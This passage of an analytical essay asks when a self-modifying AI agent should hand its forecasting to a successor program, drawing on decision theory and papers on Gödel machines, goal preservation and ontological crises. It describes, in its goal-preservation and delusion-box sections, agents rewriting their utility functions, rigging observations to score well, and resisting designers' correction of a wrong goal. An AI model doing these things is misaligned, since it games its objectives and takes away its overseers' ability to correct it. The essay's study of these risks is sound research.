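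Another argument is that an AI might never accept a valid form of reasoning that its designers left out, and would then build successors that rejected it too. Christiano thinks an effective reasoner would come to accept any form of reasoning that led to correct predictions, much as it accepts a law of nature.

He is right that Löb's theorem is no reason for A to ignore a good log. The theorem limits what A can prove, and A can be confident in B without a proof. But he assumes the agent is already as good as a person at estimating how well a successor will reason, even when the successor reasons better than the agent does. A's original question was whether its estimates about B deserve that confidence, and A can't check them for decisions B would make in situations neither has faced.

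People who leave the problem to a human-level AI must already have solved a version of it, because they have to decide whether to trust that AI's judgement about its successors. Demski and colleagues list trust between people and AI systems among the main applications of tiling theorems, though they admit that the theorems are far from being of practical use. Christiano himself says it is still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or how the output of a reasoning process can count as evidence. He would study these questions directly, with techniques quite different from the theorems about approving successors.

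## Can a more reliable way of forming beliefs harm the agent's goals?

Even if A could trust B's reasoning, it would still have to consider what B's beliefs would lead to. A runs the flood gate to keep the harbour dry and the ships moving, and it wants accurate forecasts mainly because they help with that. Writers on self-modification usually expect an agent to welcome better beliefs and resist changes to its goals.

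### Why an agent would guard its goals

Decision theorists represent an agent's goals with a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless designers counteract it.

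*AGI-08 Talk* (2009) argues that when a system changes itself, the change affects everything it does afterwards. Judged by its current standards, the system will do better from then on if it learns to learn faster, but worse if the change subtly alters its goals. For example, an agent that loves books might take a suggestion from an arsonist and end up wanting to burn them.

A well-known thought experiment illustrates the same point. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because, when he decides, he still wants nobody to be killed and can foresee the killings. That he might be content afterward, doing what he then wanted, doesn't change his decision. If the pill only made him better at predicting which negotiations would prevent violence, he would have good reason to take it.

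*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. This may be right, but Gandhi can refuse the pill even if rationality doesn't require him to preserve his goals. He still has his old goal when he decides, and swallowing the pill would serve that goal worse than refusing.

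Demski agrees in *Reflective Bayesianism* that agents will tend to protect themselves from arbitrary changes to their values. He adds that no law of Bayesian reasoning makes an agent's own utility function the best one, so an agent may welcome some changes. Omohundro himself describes an exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire to retaliate, even if retaliating would harm it, and then show the other side that it has done so. If the threat deters an attack, the change serves the agent's original goals.

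Demski's claim is broader, since he allows an agent to prefer another utility function much as it can prefer another probability distribution. But A prefers a factoring program's output to its own guess because the program is more likely to be right about 8,051. An agent that prefers other goals needs some other standard by which they are better, and Demski doesn't supply one. If that standard is its present goals, as with retaliation, Omohundro's argument still holds.

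### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, tested Omohundro's argument mathematically. In their model, one part of each action affects the world and the other selects the agent's next policy or utility function. They found that whether the agent misuses the ability to modify itself depends on how it calculates the value of an action.

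The safe calculation, in simplified notation, is

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = *E*[*u*(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, π′)].

Here *h* is the agent's history so far, *a* is an action that includes choosing the next policy π′, and *h*′ is the history after the next observation. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. The agent judges the future by its present utility function *u*, but predicts that the new policy π′ will choose its later actions. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent *realistic*. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but predicts that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever changes it makes to itself.

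Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards between 0 and 1. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that a constant reward of 1 per move is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Suppose also that the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 if it keeps playing properly and 0.1 if it stops caring about its moves. (These figures are illustrative.)

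| Agent | Value it expects from leaving itself alone | Value it expects from the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might rewrite itself or damage its own circuits by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its utility function alone, because it foresees that its later self would lose at chess if the function changed.

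Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will also act optimally by the original utility function, in the situations the agent actually reaches. They argue by contradiction. If the agent switched to a policy that would act worse after some possible observation, keeping the old policy would have had a strictly higher expected value, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability. The switch would therefore not have been optimal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. The later proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

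Such an agent is safe only in the sense that it keeps pursuing its original goal. If the designers specified the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also stop exploring, because experiments usually reduce utility in the short term, and could then be left with a false picture of the world.

### The same test for a change of beliefs

Everitt and colleagues hold the agent's beliefs fixed, so their theorems don't cover an agent that replaces its way of forming beliefs. What follows is an inference from their reasoning.

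Suppose a third program, C, predicts with certainty that the harbour will never flood. If A judged C by the results C itself predicts, A would install it, because C predicts no damage. This is the counterpart of the hedonistic agent's mistake. If A instead assumed that its own forecasts would keep operating the gate whichever program it installed, it would see no difference between B and C and, like the ignorant agent, might install either.

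A realistic A would predict what B will forecast, and so what B will do with the gate, and then judge the results by its present goals, using its present credences. By this test, A has no reason to protect its beliefs for their own sake. B may close the gate on more of the nights when the water will rise, and A can expect this without knowing which nights those are. However, a successor with different goals can do better by A's present standards only in special cases like retaliation.

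However, the theorem gives little reassurance to an agent that needs B. It concerns an agent whose policy is already the best possible according to its beliefs, so a longer calculation would teach it nothing. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the option to self-modify is no longer harmless when rationality is limited. It covers four defects, including an inaccurate model of the environment. Self-modification can then make performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that started with the right goals can gradually lose them. So A can't assume it would recognise a harmful replacement just because it is judging by its present goals.

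### Agents that choose what they perceive

An agent might also improve its accuracy score by making its observations easier to predict. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this possibility with an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, which sits between the agent and the world and changes the agent's observations however the agent has programmed it to.

They argue that three of the four agents they consider would use the box. A reward-seeking agent would have the box report the maximum reward. If its average reward without the box were 0.5, it would start using the box by the time its credence that it had a box exceeded 1 / (2 − 0.5), or about 0.67. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations would feed itself the shortest sequence that counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent would feed itself a predictable sequence, because it might fail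 to predict real observations.

The last of these is a warning for A. If a forecaster wanted only a low Brier score, it could get a perfect one without knowing anything about the weather. It could rig the rain gauge to report a dry day every day, then always forecast a zero probability of rain.

Ring and Orseau make an exception for a knowledge-seeking agent, which wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself, so it has a reason to leave the delusion box alone most of the time. Their argument covers an agent that already knows its environment, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They describe their results as statements with supporting arguments, less rigorous than theorems.

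A realistic agent could still tamper with its observations if its goal were defined by them. Everitt and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chessboard program to report high rewards. Omohundro proposes defining the goal by what should happen in the world, so that a chess robot's goal is to win games rather than to increase the number in the register that counts its wins.

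### When the new process lacks the goal's concepts

A goal about the world has to be stated in some set of concepts, and a better belief-generating process may not use them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an agent's model of what exists its *ontology*. Suppose an agent that believes in classical physics wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and might not appear in its ontology at all. Its new beliefs are more accurate, but it can't tell which states of the new ontology satisfy its goal.

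A goal stated in terms of the world is vulnerable to a change in the agent's concepts. A goal stated in terms of observations avoids this problem, because the agent's possible observations stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc finds such a goal unsatisfactory, since the designer cares about the temperature of the room and the agent might manipulate its thermometer. The goal is therefore vulnerable to a delusion box.

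De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. The agent has a utility function *U* on the old model's states, and a function φ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average of *U* over that distribution. De Blanc chooses φ together with a second function that translates in the other direction. If you translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there and translate back, you should get nearly the same prediction as you would without translating. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures the mismatches by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the pair of functions with the smallest total.

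He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five cells. The best result from ten searches matched each new end with the old end on the same side, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the middle cell with the old second or third with about equal probability. So the new right-hand end got a utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, as one would hope.

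Other goals translate less clearly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell, the same map would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The agent would then place some value on standing in a cell it had never considered, and the new model's accuracy wouldn't show whether it should. Even for the original goal, de Blanc thinks there is a weak case that the agent should stand one step from the end, because the corridor is longer than it expected. He calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

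B might represent the harbour as a pattern of water pressures, with nothing that corresponds to A's idea of a flood. A would then need to translate its goal into B's terms before giving B control of the gate. De Blanc likewise suggests that a programmer prepare translations for all the candidate models before switching the agent on.

When A lacks concepts that B has, it is also hard to say that B is more accurate. Carr points out in *Epistemic Expansions* that epistemic decision theory normally compares belief states with the same conceptual resources. A can score both programs on the claims it understands, but that leaves out the claims that only B can express.

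### Better on average, worse about floods

Even when A and B share all their concepts, an average score can hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose both programs assign probabilities to 100 claims each night, one of which is that a surge will flood the harbour if the gate is open. On the other 99 claims, A has an average Brier score of 0.20 and B has 0.15. Surges come on 10 nights in 1,000. A gives a surge a probability of 0.5 on 20 nights, including all ten surge nights, and zero on the rest. B gives it 0.01 every night. Both are calibrated about surges, but only A assigns a higher probability on the nights when surges come.

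Closing the gate for a night costs $1,000 in delayed ships, and leaving it open during a surge costs $50,000, so closing it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a surge is above 0.02.

| Over 1,000 nights | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score on all 100 claims | 0.198 | 0.149 |
| Average Brier score on the surge claim | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Nights with the gate closed | 20 | 0 |
| Total cost | $20,000 | $500,000 |

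B's overall score is much better, but adopting it would cost the harbour $480,000. The surge claim barely affects the average because surges are rare. A would have to give that claim about a thousand times the weight of an ordinary claim before the scores favoured keeping A.

If A can run both programs, it should use its own forecasts for surges and B's for the other 99 claims. If it can run only one, it should compare how much harm each program's decisions would do to its goals, including any decisions that depend on the other 99 claims. A general accuracy score is a good guide only when errors on different claims do about the same amount of harm.

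### One false belief in exchange for many true ones

An agent that cares only about total accuracy may choose to believe something it can see is false. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) discusses a case from Hilary Greaves (2013) in which Emily sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children in a nearby summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5*x*, where *x* is her credence that there is a child in front of her.

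If Emily believes her eyes, *x* is 1 and each of the ten children has a probability of 0.5 of coming out. She expects a Brier loss of 0.25 on each of them, or 2.5 in total. If she can make herself certain that the grass is empty, all ten will come out, and she can be certain that they will. Her only loss is then 1, for the false belief about the grass. With this score, the false belief lowers her expected total loss whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse.

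Changing the score doesn't solve the problem. The logarithmic score rules out complete certainty in a falsehood, but Emily can still take a partial bribe. She expects a total loss of about 6.9 if *x* is 1 and about 4.2 if *x* is 0.05. Konek and Levinstein say that one can design such a bribe for any measure of accuracy.

Greaves concludes that rational belief can't simply be whatever maximises accuracy. Konek and Levinstein reply that she has confused the accuracy of a belief state with the effects of adopting it. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If he takes margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes "butter" when he has taken margarine, the mistake is in her record. They argue that beliefs are like the detective's record, so we should judge them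 by how well they fit the world, not by whether they cause the world to fit them. If Emily took the bribe, she would know that a credence of 1 in the first child was more accurate than her own credence of 0. On this view, her state would be irrational even though adopting it was the best way to get accurate beliefs.

This is a good defence of accuracy as a standard for beliefs, but it doesn't protect an agent that chooses its own way of forming beliefs. Adopting B is an act, and Konek and Levinstein grant that taking the bribe is the best act for someone who wants only accuracy. If A chose its successor to maximise total accuracy, it could install a program that is certain of something A can see is false.

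A ban on all such trades would be too strict. Sharadin argues in *Epistemic Consequentialism* that a ban isn't justified by the complaint that trade-offs ignore the separateness of propositions, which is modelled on the separateness of persons in ethics. Some trades also seem acceptable. *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* compares Emily with Christensen's example of an amateur fish enthusiast who meets an expert. He can use a machine to replace one of his beliefs about fish with the expert's, but the machine would have to change other beliefs to keep them all coherent, and it might remove some true ones. Using it still seems reasonable if he gains enough true beliefs in return.

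The essay considers several explanations for the difference between the two cases. One is that the fish enthusiast knows where his new beliefs came from, so having them is evidence that they are true. But the trade would still seem acceptable if the machine also made him forget that he had used it. The remaining difference is how important the beliefs are. A mistake about the colour of an angelfish affects little else, whereas Emily would have to believe that her senses were unreliable, and much of her other thinking depends on her senses.

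The same holds for B. A might accept a few false beliefs about fish in return for better weather forecasts, but not a false certainty that the tide gauge never fails. If the gauge stuck at low water, B would go on trusting it and leave the gate open while the harbour flooded.

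## Should the agent switch at once or wait?

A's evidence about B is never complete. A may be 90% confident that B would run the flood gate better. The other 10% is the chance that B has a hidden fault, such as being wrongly certain that the tide gauge works. A can switch tonight and risk such a fault, or check for faults first and make worse forecasts in the meantime.

### What a test is worth

This illustrative model uses invented figures. A will run the gate for 100 more periods. There is a 0.9 probability that B would gain 1 unit per period compared with keeping A, and a 0.1 probability that B has a hidden fault and would lose 2 units per period.

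If A switches for good at once, it expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, compared with nothing if it never switches. But suppose A can first run B alongside itself for five periods without acting on B's forecasts, and that this test is certain to reveal any fault. A will then switch only if B is better, with 95 periods left to benefit, so it expects to gain 0.9 × 95 = 85.5.

The test costs A five units if B is better and saves it 200 if B is worse. In general, let *p* be A's credence that B is better, *g* the gain per period if it is, *l* the loss per period if it isn't, and *T* the number of periods left. A decisive test lasting *n* periods is worth running when

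*n* × *p* × *g* < (1 − *p*) × *l* × *T*.

With these figures, testing is better than switching at once if *n* is below 20 / 0.9, or about 22 periods. If A were 99% confident in B, the limit would be two periods. The limit also depends on how much time is left. With 1,000 periods left, it would be 222, but with 20 left, even the five-period test would be too long, since it would yield 13.5 and switching at once would yield 14.

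Real tests are rarely decisive. If the five-period test is right only 90% of the time, whether B is good or bad, A expects to gain 75 by following it, which is still better than 70. Below about 85% accuracy, the test isn't worth five periods. A can lose less while it waits by consulting B during the test, which gives it some of B's benefit before it decides.

### When A can change back

Suppose A could switch now and switch back if B turned out to be worse. If A took ten periods to notice the fault, it would lose 20 units with a bad B instead of 200, and its expected gain would be 90 − 2 = 88.

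| What A does | Gain if B is better | Gain if B is worse | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own process | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches for good at once | 100 | −200 | 70 |
| Tests for five periods, then switches for good if B passes | 95 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Switches at once, and changes back after ten periods if B is worse | 100 | −20 | 88 |

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *option value*. If the switch is irreversible, A can keep its choice open only by waiting, and waiting five periods is worth 15.5 units. If the switch is reversible, A keeps the choice open even after switching, so waiting for the test loses 2.5 units.

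Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, point out that a system can often return to a saved version of itself but may not recover the resources it has spent or the opportunities it would have had on another path. In the model, suppose that a bad B does permanent damage before A removes it, such as letting the harbour flood. If the damage exceeds 25 units, testing first is better again, because a 10% chance of losing 25 units cancels the 2.5-unit advantage of switching at once.

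Once A has overwritten itself with B, it is also B that has to judge whether B is working. Any coherent B is immodest in Lewis's sense, even a faulty one. B might still learn from a bad record, but a fault can distort how it reads that record. For example, if B is certain that the tide gauge never fails, it will conclude that any report of flooding that contradicts the gauge is mistaken.

Let *m* be the probability that a bad B misses its own fault for the whole 100 periods. The expected gain from the reversible switch is 88 − 18*m*. If B always misses the fault, the gain is 70, the same as for a permanent switch. Testing first is better if *m* is above 2.5 / 18, or about 14%. So the ability to undo the switch is worth much less if only B can decide to use it. A could avoid this by letting someone else decide whether to switch back, such as a harbour official with a separate gauge.

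### A machine that must show that waiting is worse

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical program that has to settle the question of timing before it rewrites itself. Its initial software contains a routine for acting in the world and a second routine that searches for proofs. The machine also has axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function, which takes the cost of computing into account. The search routine produces candidate rewrites along with attempted proofs that they are useful. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that, at some specified time *t*,

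*u*(switch at *t*) > *u*(do not switch at *t*).

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps running its present software, including the search for proofs, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. In the illustrative model, a machine that compared only B with A would switch at the start, since 70 is more than zero. A Gödel machine that could run the five-period test would wait, because continuing is worth 85.5. Once B had passed the test, switching would be worth 95 and waiting one more period only 94, so the machine could switch if it could prove this.

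Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal" because the machine has proved that starting it now is better than waiting for the search to produce another. The rewrite may still not be the best possible program, since the comparison depends on the machine's axioms and on how it searches. The machine can sometimes prove that a rewrite is worthwhile without calculating exact values. For example, if it can double the speed of part of its proof search early in a long lifetime, it may easily prove that the change is worth the few moments it takes.

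Finding the proof also takes time, and the machine may have changed in the meantime. Each proof therefore concerns a switch at a particular time, and the machine checks that it can still switch by then. Schmidhuber describes a more permissive version that switches once it has proved that switching is at least as good as continuing.

A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove useful. This doesn't trouble Schmidhuber, who thinks humans can't do much without a proof either. But people often adopt better methods because those methods have a good record. The machine could also reason about records, because it can prove claims about expected utility. However, Wu and colleagues note that the necessary model and proof are hard to obtain for a complex learning system. Until the machine has a proof, it keeps its old software, even if a mistaken delay would do more harm than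 a mistaken switch. And if the new software also acts on proofs, Löb's theorem limits what the old software can prove about it.

### Evidence instead of proof

Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. A candidate has to beat the present version on fresh data, and the permitted chance of error gets smaller with each attempt. For example, the *k*th attempt can have an error rate of 0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first attempt and about 0.05% for the tenth. If the tests are valid, the system then has at most a 5% chance of adopting any change that isn't an improvement, however many it tries.

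One of their tests requires the average improvement over *n* comparisons to exceed √(2 ln(1/α) / *n*), where α is the permitted error rate. In A's 100-day log, B's Brier score was better by 0.10 on average, but the threshold for the first candidate is 0.27. B would have to keep the same average advantage for 738 days to pass, or about 1,540 days if it were the tenth candidate. This test is very cautious because it allows for the largest possible variation in daily scores. B's advantage in the log is about three times its standard error if the days are independent, so a test that used the observed variation would need far fewer days. But if A picked B because of this log, A should test it on new days.

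Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a system could avoid every bad change by rejecting all changes, so they also measure how much improvement a rule for accepting changes allows and how much testing it needs. In one experiment, a program could change how finely it approximated the area under a curve. One rule adopted any change that looked better on eight sample tasks. At one of the two accuracy levels they tried, this rule led to at least one worthless change in 76.5% of its 40-round runs, though some of these changes simply made no difference.

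The guarantee also requires that the candidate can't change the test, the test data or the record of past attempts, so the system can improve itself only within limits set by its designers. This prevents B from being used to evaluate itself, but it also means the system can't use the same certificate to approve a better test.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites the code around a fixed language model, tests each new version on programming tasks, and keeps every version that can still edit code. Any of these versions can become the parent of the next one, so the system doesn't depend on a single successor. Over 80 rounds, the best score on a set of SWE-bench tasks rose from 20% to 50%. A variant that kept only its latest working version did worse, because a bad change made later improvements harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors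 scored lower than their parents, so a rule that immediately discarded every apparent failure would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the design so that the system can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, but keeps the tests fixed.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) also allows the judges to change. It divides the search into stages and keeps the same judge throughout each one. At the end of a stage, a new judge replaces the old one only if it scores higher on a separate set of examples with known answers or human ratings. After a replacement, the system discards the scores that depended on the old judge. When the system used a changing code reviewer as an additional judge, it produced a programming agent that passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for one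 produced with fixed evaluation.

The system compares judges by a cautious estimate of their success rates, set so that the true rate has only a 5% chance of being lower. A new judge with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 gets an estimate of about 0.64. An old one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73, so the system keeps using it until the new judge has a longer record. To stop judges from favouring AI-generated papers, Iacob and colleagues also showed new judges some that the previous judge had accepted, and rewarded the new judges for rejecting them.

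All these systems have an outside standard that the new process can't alter during testing. They can also try changes quickly because a failed version in an isolated test environment mostly wastes computing time. A could test B's forecasts in the same way, but giving a bad B control of the real gate could flood the harbour.

### Small mistakes that grow

An agent that chooses its successors slightly badly may do much worse in the end. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose first choice is within ε of the best available, measured by discounted utility. If γ is the discount factor, they prove that the agent's expected loss from step *t* onwards can be as large as

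ε / γ^(*t* − 1),

up to the most it could possibly lose, which is 1 / (1 − γ).

A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t* − 1) × δ when the agent makes its first choice, so a change that does serious harm much later can look like a tiny mistake now. Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, so the most the agent could lose is 10. The possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 1 at step 23, and 10 by step 45, when the agent may have lost everything it could have gained.

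Inaccurate beliefs don't have this effect on their own. An agent that always does what is best according to slightly wrong beliefs may lose something from the start, but the limit on its loss doesn't grow. Such an agent never accepts a modification that looks worse by those beliefs. A's trouble with factoring could be more serious, because an agent that can't finish its calculations may choose an action that its beliefs don't support.

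The theorem describes the worst case, for an agent that can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects. It shows that keeping each mistake small is not enough to prevent deterioration, though not that most self-modifying agents will deteriorate. Tětek and colleagues add that knowing how large its errors are may not help an agent, since its reasoning about how to allow for them is subject to the same errors. Reflecting longer before the switch might therefore not help unless it included an independent check.

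### What a test can't show about a permanent change

The five-period test also depends on B continuing as it began. In a remark on their 2025 tiling theorems, Demski and colleagues suggest that an agent can't learn how good a permanent self-modification is, because at any finite time it won't have observed all the consequences. They offer this as an intuition, without proof.

The problem doesn't arise in the model because the model ends after 100 periods and assumes that B's quality never changes. Suppose instead that one in ten of the versions of B that pass the test becomes faulty after period 50, perhaps because winter conditions are new to B. If A tests first and then switches for good, its expected gain falls from 85.5 to 72. If someone else keeps monitoring B and removes it ten periods after the fault appears, the expected gain is 79.2.

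A can learn from a temporary trial, such as letting B run the gate for ten nights and then comparing the results. With enough trials, A may have good reason to expect the next ten nights to go well too. But to conclude that B should run the gate forever, A must also assume that later conditions will resemble those of the trials. More testing can make this assumption more plausible, but no finite set of trials covers everything B might do.

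### Giving up on a good rule

Besides keeping a bad B, A might abandon a good one. The physician who finds that a printed table predicts relapses better than she does could adopt the table and then overrule it whenever a patient seems unusual. Ahlstrom-Vij (2019) argues in *Esoteric Reliabilism* that people often do this because they overrate their own judgement.

Robyn Dawes and colleagues reviewed nearly 100 studies that compared statistical rules with expert judgement. In almost every study, the rules did at least as well as the experts. Some exceptions to a rule are real. For example, if someone has just broken a leg, an agent should disregard a formula's prediction of how often that person will go to the cinema. But people tend to see far more exceptions than there are, and they end up less accurate than if they had always followed the rule.

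In one kind of experiment, a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on about 75% of trials, as if they could tell when red was coming. If their guesses are unrelated to the actual sequence, they are right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

This matters for a switch that A can undo. Let *f* be the probability that someone wrongly removes a good B after ten periods, losing the gain from the remaining 90. If bad versions are still always caught, the expected gain from the reversible switch is 88 − 81*f*, which is less than the 85.5 from testing first if *f* is more than about 3%. Wrongly removing a good B matters more here than failing to catch a bad one because B is much more likely to be good.

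Ahlstrom-Vij thinks most people would do better to treat certain rules as basic principles, so that abandoning them isn't an option. This keeps them from abandoning a good rule, but also from correcting a bad one. In the model, someone who does this gains 70 by switching immediately and permanently, which beats the reversible switch only if *f* is above about 22%. So his advice suits people who often override rules they have good reason to trust, but it would hurt an agent that seldom makes this mistake.

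His argument doesn't always favour waiting. If A is a reliable rule and B is the agent's own clever new idea, overconfidence is a reason to distrust the case for B. But if A is the physician's judgement and B is the table, overconfidence may be why she delays. In both cases, the agent should be suspicious of the option that relies more on her own ability.

Detailed feedback can reduce overconfidence. In a procedure used by the psychologists Winston Sieck and Hal Arkes, people estimate how well calibrated they are, study graphs of their actual calibration, and answer questions about them. Ahlstrom-Vij doubts that this would be practical in ordinary life, where people rarely have records of their judgements. The procedure would be easier for a forecasting program that stores every forecast. A could also record how often it would have overruled B and whether it would have been right.

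### What waiting costs

While A waits, it keeps making the errors that gave it a reason to switch. In the model, A loses an average of 0.9 units for each period of delay, because B is probably better. It could lose far more if it leaves the gate open one night during a surge. If A's forecasts are already causing disasters, a small chance that the test will prevent a bad switch may not justify running it.

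A may also lose the chance to switch while it is testing. Suppose B has a 5% chance of becoming permanently unavailable in each period of the test, perhaps because its owner withdraws the offer. A then has a 77% chance of still being able to switch after five periods, and its expected gain from testing first falls from 85.5 to about 66. Switching at once is better whenever the chance of losing B is above about 4% per period.

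An impatient agent also has less reason to wait. If A's discount factor is 0.9 per period, switching for good at once is worth about 7 and testing first about 5.3. Testing loses A some early gains, while most of the harm from a permanent mistake comes in later periods, to which A gives little weight. With these figures, A would skip the test if its discount factor were below about 0.95. Discounting is a reason to hurry only if A really cares less about later periods. If its designers added discounting just to make planning easier, A will take a risk they wouldn't want it to take.

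### Committing before the evidence arrives

Sometimes an agent has a reason to change itself before it learns anything more. *Counterfactual mugging* is a thought experiment in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, you expect to gain $45 by committing to pay. Once you see heads, paying just costs you $10. If you expect to refuse then, you have a reason to bind yourself before the toss.

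In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen explains this as a conflict between an agent's earlier and later selves. Before the toss, the agent cares about what happens in both cases. After heads, it no longer bases its decisions on the tails case, so from the earlier self's point of view it has acquired different goals. An updateless agent avoids the conflict because it still gives weight to the case that didn't happen.

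The same problem arises when an agent learns by thinking. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, with an even digit counting as heads. Before the agent calculates the digit, it gives each case a probability of about 1/2 and wants to commit to paying. Afterwards, it may know that the favourable case was never possible. So it may want to rewrite itself before calculating the digit, just as A might want to fix its policy before running B.

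Benson-Tilsen's proposed remedy is a *thin logical prior*, a fixed set of starting beliefs that an agent could use to choose a policy, including how to respond to the results of later calculations. The prior would have to be simple enough to compute without learning new mathematical facts, but rich enough to predict what different policies would lead to. Benson-Tilsen presents constructing one as an open problem. An agent could instead calculate one set of beliefs and let it determine every later calculation. That agent would probably be stable, but only because it kept doing whatever looked best at one early moment.

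This reason for haste applies only when what an agent would do in one case affects what happens to it in another. Good's theorem doesn't cover such cases. If A is only deciding how to respond to a barometer, the theorem applies and A has no such reason to commit early.

Where other agents do respond to predictions or commitments, the pressure to act early can be dangerous. Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents may rush to bind themselves before others do, and that the results can be disastrous. He is concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options arose. Such an agent will give in to a threat if that is now its best option, even if the other side created the situation maliciously, so others gain by committing to threats before it can commit to resisting them.

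For example, suppose two agents each demand a share of $100. If their demands add up to $100 or less, each gets what it demanded, but otherwise both get nothing. If one visibly commits to demanding $80, the other does best by accepting $20. Each therefore wants to commit first, and can do so sooner by spending less time thinking. But if both commit to demanding $80 before either sees the other's commitment, both get nothing. Each had a sensible reason to hurry, but both would have done better by splitting the money equally.

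Commitments can also help agents cooperate. For example, an agent could commit to cooperate only if the other has made the same commitment, according to a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on conflict between powerful AI systems. But according to the same agenda, the ability to make credible commitments could also let agents lock in incompatible demands. The online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent system could resist pressure from another agent by not simulating that agent until after making its own commitment. In April 2025, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the proposal might stop slightly incompatible demands from leading to disaster.

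An agent that commits early can still respond to later evidence. Demski and colleagues describe a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the best policy is to pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 11/12, so the agent should refuse. But if the predictor considers what the agent would do after every possible set of practice tosses, the agent should always pay.

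So the best early commitment may be a policy that leaves much of the decision until later. Demski and colleagues want an agent to use new information whenever doing so is advantageous, but they say it isn't yet clear how to achieve this when the information comes from the agent's own thinking. An agent that committed before solving this problem would be relying on its earliest and least informed beliefs. The tide doesn't depend on predictions of what A will do, so such predictions give A no reason to hand over the gate before testing B.
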